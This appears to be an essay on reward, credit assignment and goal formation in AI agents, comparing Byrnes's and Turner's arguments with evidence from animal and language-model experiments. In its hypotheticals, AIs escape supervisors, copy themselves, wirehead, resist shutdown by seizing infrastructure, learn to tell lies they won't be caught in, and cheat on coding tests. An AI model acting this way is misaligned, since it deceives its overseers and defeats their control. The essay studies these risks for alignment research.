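A capable agent will probably recover from most of these errors, partly because coincidences average out, as they do when a language model trains on many answers. Someone who wears their lucky underwear every day will win nothing on most days, while hard work will keep leading to rewards. But averaging doesn't help if the wrong concept comes with the reward every time, or predicts the reward better than the intended concept does.

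A capable agent should also be better at working out causes. It can learn that Tessa has a twin and find out where Jessa was that day. It can run experiments, as Volodin's agent did when it ate without holding a key. This is probably the best reason to think advanced AI won't have many simple superstitions.

According to Byrnes, though, an agent can correct a belief without correcting the desire that came from it. He has never taken cocaine but is confident that it would give him intense feelings. He is still mostly indifferent to the idea of taking it, because reading about a drug doesn't train his value function the way taking it would. Similarly, someone who learns that Jessa was abroad on the day of the punch may still flinch when she walks in.

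An agent that keeps learning has another protection, because it tests its values whenever it acts on them. If it overrates a plan, it will try the plan and get less reward than it expected. Learners misled by an early lucky win eventually give up a bad action for the same reason.

Byrnes accepts this reply in most cases. In an online discussion, he told a critic who worried about lasting errors that a mistaken value usually corrects itself this way. He gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. After learning that losing its queen is bad, such a program can still discover that sacrificing the queen sometimes wins.

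Byrnes makes two exceptions. An agent can't learn from a mistake in time if the action is irreversible, such as rewriting its own reward function or copying itself onto other computers. An AI that wrongly values escaping from its supervisors needs to succeed only once. The agent also gets no correction if it deliberately avoids the situations that would provide it. Byrnes does this himself by never smoking, because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes. Such avoidance is good for an AI's designers if it protects the desires they intended, but it can also protect a mistake. Animals that avoid a harmless place also miss the evidence that it is harmless, but they aren't trying to keep their fear.

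Fears may be another exception, although Byrnes doesn't list them with the other two. Drawing on the writer Scott Alexander's idea of a "trapped prior", he thinks that for some bodily reactions, the brain's prediction of the reaction can trigger it. If the mere thought of a spider causes alarm, the alarm seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous, and the fear may persist through encounters with thousands of harmless ones. Something similar could explain why Solomon's dogs kept jumping, though nobody has shown that it does.

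The critic thought that Byrnes was considering only situations that were slightly new. A person might conclude by abstract reasoning that any conscious mind matters, even if it is a computer program, or that only flesh-and-blood humans matter. The critic doubted that the brain's rewards would ever correct either conclusion. Byrnes replied that the rewards could, because believing that a program is suffering might itself feel bad. But he agreed that people can't write a reward function that would reliably judge an AI's behavior all the way to superintelligence.

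The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to about how often a learner corrects itself. Byrnes is concerned about a few mistakes with very large consequences. An agent's record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about those mistakes, because ordinary tasks are where self-correction works.

### When more accurate credit makes things worse

Byrnes argues that designers shouldn't want an agent to predict reward as accurately as possible, because an agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current into their own brains.

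Byrnes calls the resulting dilemma a Catch-22. If the value function predicted reward perfectly, it would give a very high score to a plan to seize the reward signal, and the agent would carry out the plan. If it doesn't predict reward perfectly, the agent's goals don't match the rewards that were supposed to shape them.

An AI that wanted only to enjoy its own reward signal could still be dangerous, because it would realize that people were likely to shut it down and repair it. Byrnes therefore expects it to secure its position first, perhaps by taking control of its surroundings or of the power grid.

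Better predictions can do harm well before an agent thinks of wireheading. Suppose an AI tells its supervisor 100 lies. The supervisor catches 80 of them and gives each a reward of −1, but believes the other 20 and gives each a reward of +1. If the AI's only relevant concept is "lying", it learns the average,

$$0.8\times(-1) + 0.2\times(+1) = -0.6,$$

and avoids lying. Its predictions are poor, with an average squared error of 0.64. Now suppose it learns to tell in advance which lies the supervisor will catch. It can then predict −1 for those and +1 for the rest, which reduces the error to zero. It has also come to value the lies that it expects to get away with.

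The AI in this example eventually assigns credit correctly. The fault is in the rewards, which depend on what the supervisor believes. While the AI had only a crude concept of lying, it assigned credit incorrectly, which happened to hide that fault.

Designers could try to freeze the value function while it is still crude. Byrnes doubts that simply switching off its learning after a set time would work. An AI might learn "don't get caught" before "don't lie", because the supervisor's annoyance follows directly from catching the lie, and then there would be no good time to stop.

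He finds it more promising to block only some of the changes, and he thinks human compassion works partly like this. In his account, people learn to recognize suffering from others who are physically present, and the brain stops updating this ability when nobody is there. As a result, most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though they could get away with it. A reader of the essay objected that for most of history people showed little compassion for slaves they saw every day, and suggested that people learn much of their morality from culture.

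Stopping changes to an agent's goals also has drawbacks. Its final goals would then depend on what it happened to learn first, much as luck determined which action a reward-inaction learner settled on. Its concepts could also shift after its desires were fixed. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to do whatever its designer wants and at first thinks of the designer as having one consistent set of wishes. When it learns that people want contradictory things, it is no longer clear what its goal refers to.

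Byrnes proposes that designers judge each change to the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to what they intended, even if it makes the agent's predictions worse. He doesn't claim that this is a solution. The standard is sensible, but applying it would require a way to see what the agent values, and prediction error can't provide that.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

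Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents will not necessarily want reward. He describes reward as strengthening the thoughts and decisions that led to it, so whether an agent also comes to want reward depends on what those thoughts were.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot has been thinking about trash, so it comes to care about putting trash away. If it later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button. If the robot pressed the button, that would train it to press buttons, and then less trash would end up in the can. Turner adds that if the room had blue walls, nobody would assume that the robot must come to want blue walls, even though they were also present for every reward.

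Turner and Byrnes both think that an agent comes to value what it was thinking about when the reward arrived, and that it does not automatically judge its plans by how much reward they will bring. They disagree about what happens as the agent gets smarter. Turner expects an agent that cares about trash to protect that goal, while Byrnes expects further experience to keep moving its values toward the reward function, including its loopholes, unless something prevents it. Byrnes's essay counts another of Turner's proposals among the hopeful cases, in which an agent with good desires keeps them from changing.

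If Turner is right, wireheading is less likely, but misassigned credit matters more. The robot's goals would depend on which thoughts got credit for the reward. If it had been thinking about the person's approval each time it was rewarded, it might have learned to care about approval and let the trash pile up whenever nobody was watching.

Turner limited his argument mainly to policy gradient methods. A post titled *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments on how far the argument extends, and cites the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. Whether a program optimizes reward probably depends on its algorithm. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is much closer to having reward as its goal than one whose past rewards only made certain actions more likely.

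Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would develop other goals before it had any concept of reward. A language model, however, learns about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can get credit from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that reliably prefers getting reward to doing its task. Models often cheat on coding tests, but he argues that this doesn't show whether they prefer reward, because a model whose only goal was to pass the tests would cheat in the same way.

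### Evidence from animals and language models

Because Byrnes bases his account on the brain, animal experiments bear on it most directly. Tang's mice made temporary errors, which fits both the claim that credit is misassigned and the reply that learners recover. The avoidance experiments fit Byrnes's exception for situations that an agent stays away from. But all of these experiments measured movements and fears. None tested whether a thought gets credit because it is active when a reward arrives, or whether an abstract goal can form that way.

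Byrnes offers human superstition as an example of failed credit assignment, but the evidence for it is weaker than he implies. Accidental rewards produced superstitions in only a few of Ono's students. A gambler with a lucky shirt may simply believe that it helps him win. In Byrnes's terms, that is a mistake in the gambler's model of the world, and his desires may be ordinary. The distinction matters because argument or a few careful tests can correct a false belief but might not change a misplaced desire.

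Byrnes warns against drawing conclusions about brain-like AGI from language models. He thinks the models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human writing, which helps them follow instructions sensibly but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. If he is right, a chatbot's behavior, good or bad, is weak evidence about the goals a brain-like system would acquire.

Most of the language-model experiments also used GRPO, which has no learned value function. Any goals such a model has are mixed in with everything else it has learned, so researchers can't easily tell whether misassigned credit changed its goals or only its behavior. For example, nothing in OpenAI's account of the goblins suggests that its models mentioned them to achieve a goal.

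The experiments are still relevant to the first step of Byrnes's argument, because Egashira's and Yang's results show that irrelevant features can get credit in modern AI systems as well as in animals. The difference between the two kinds of system may shrink if developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation.

The later steps, in which a credited concept becomes a goal and the agent then protects it, have much less support. Researchers could test them by training a planning agent with an irrelevant feature present at every reward, then separating the two and checking whether the agent makes new plans to obtain the feature. They could also offer the agent a chance to learn that the feature is worthless. An agent that had come to want the feature might refuse, while one with only a bad habit would have no reason to.
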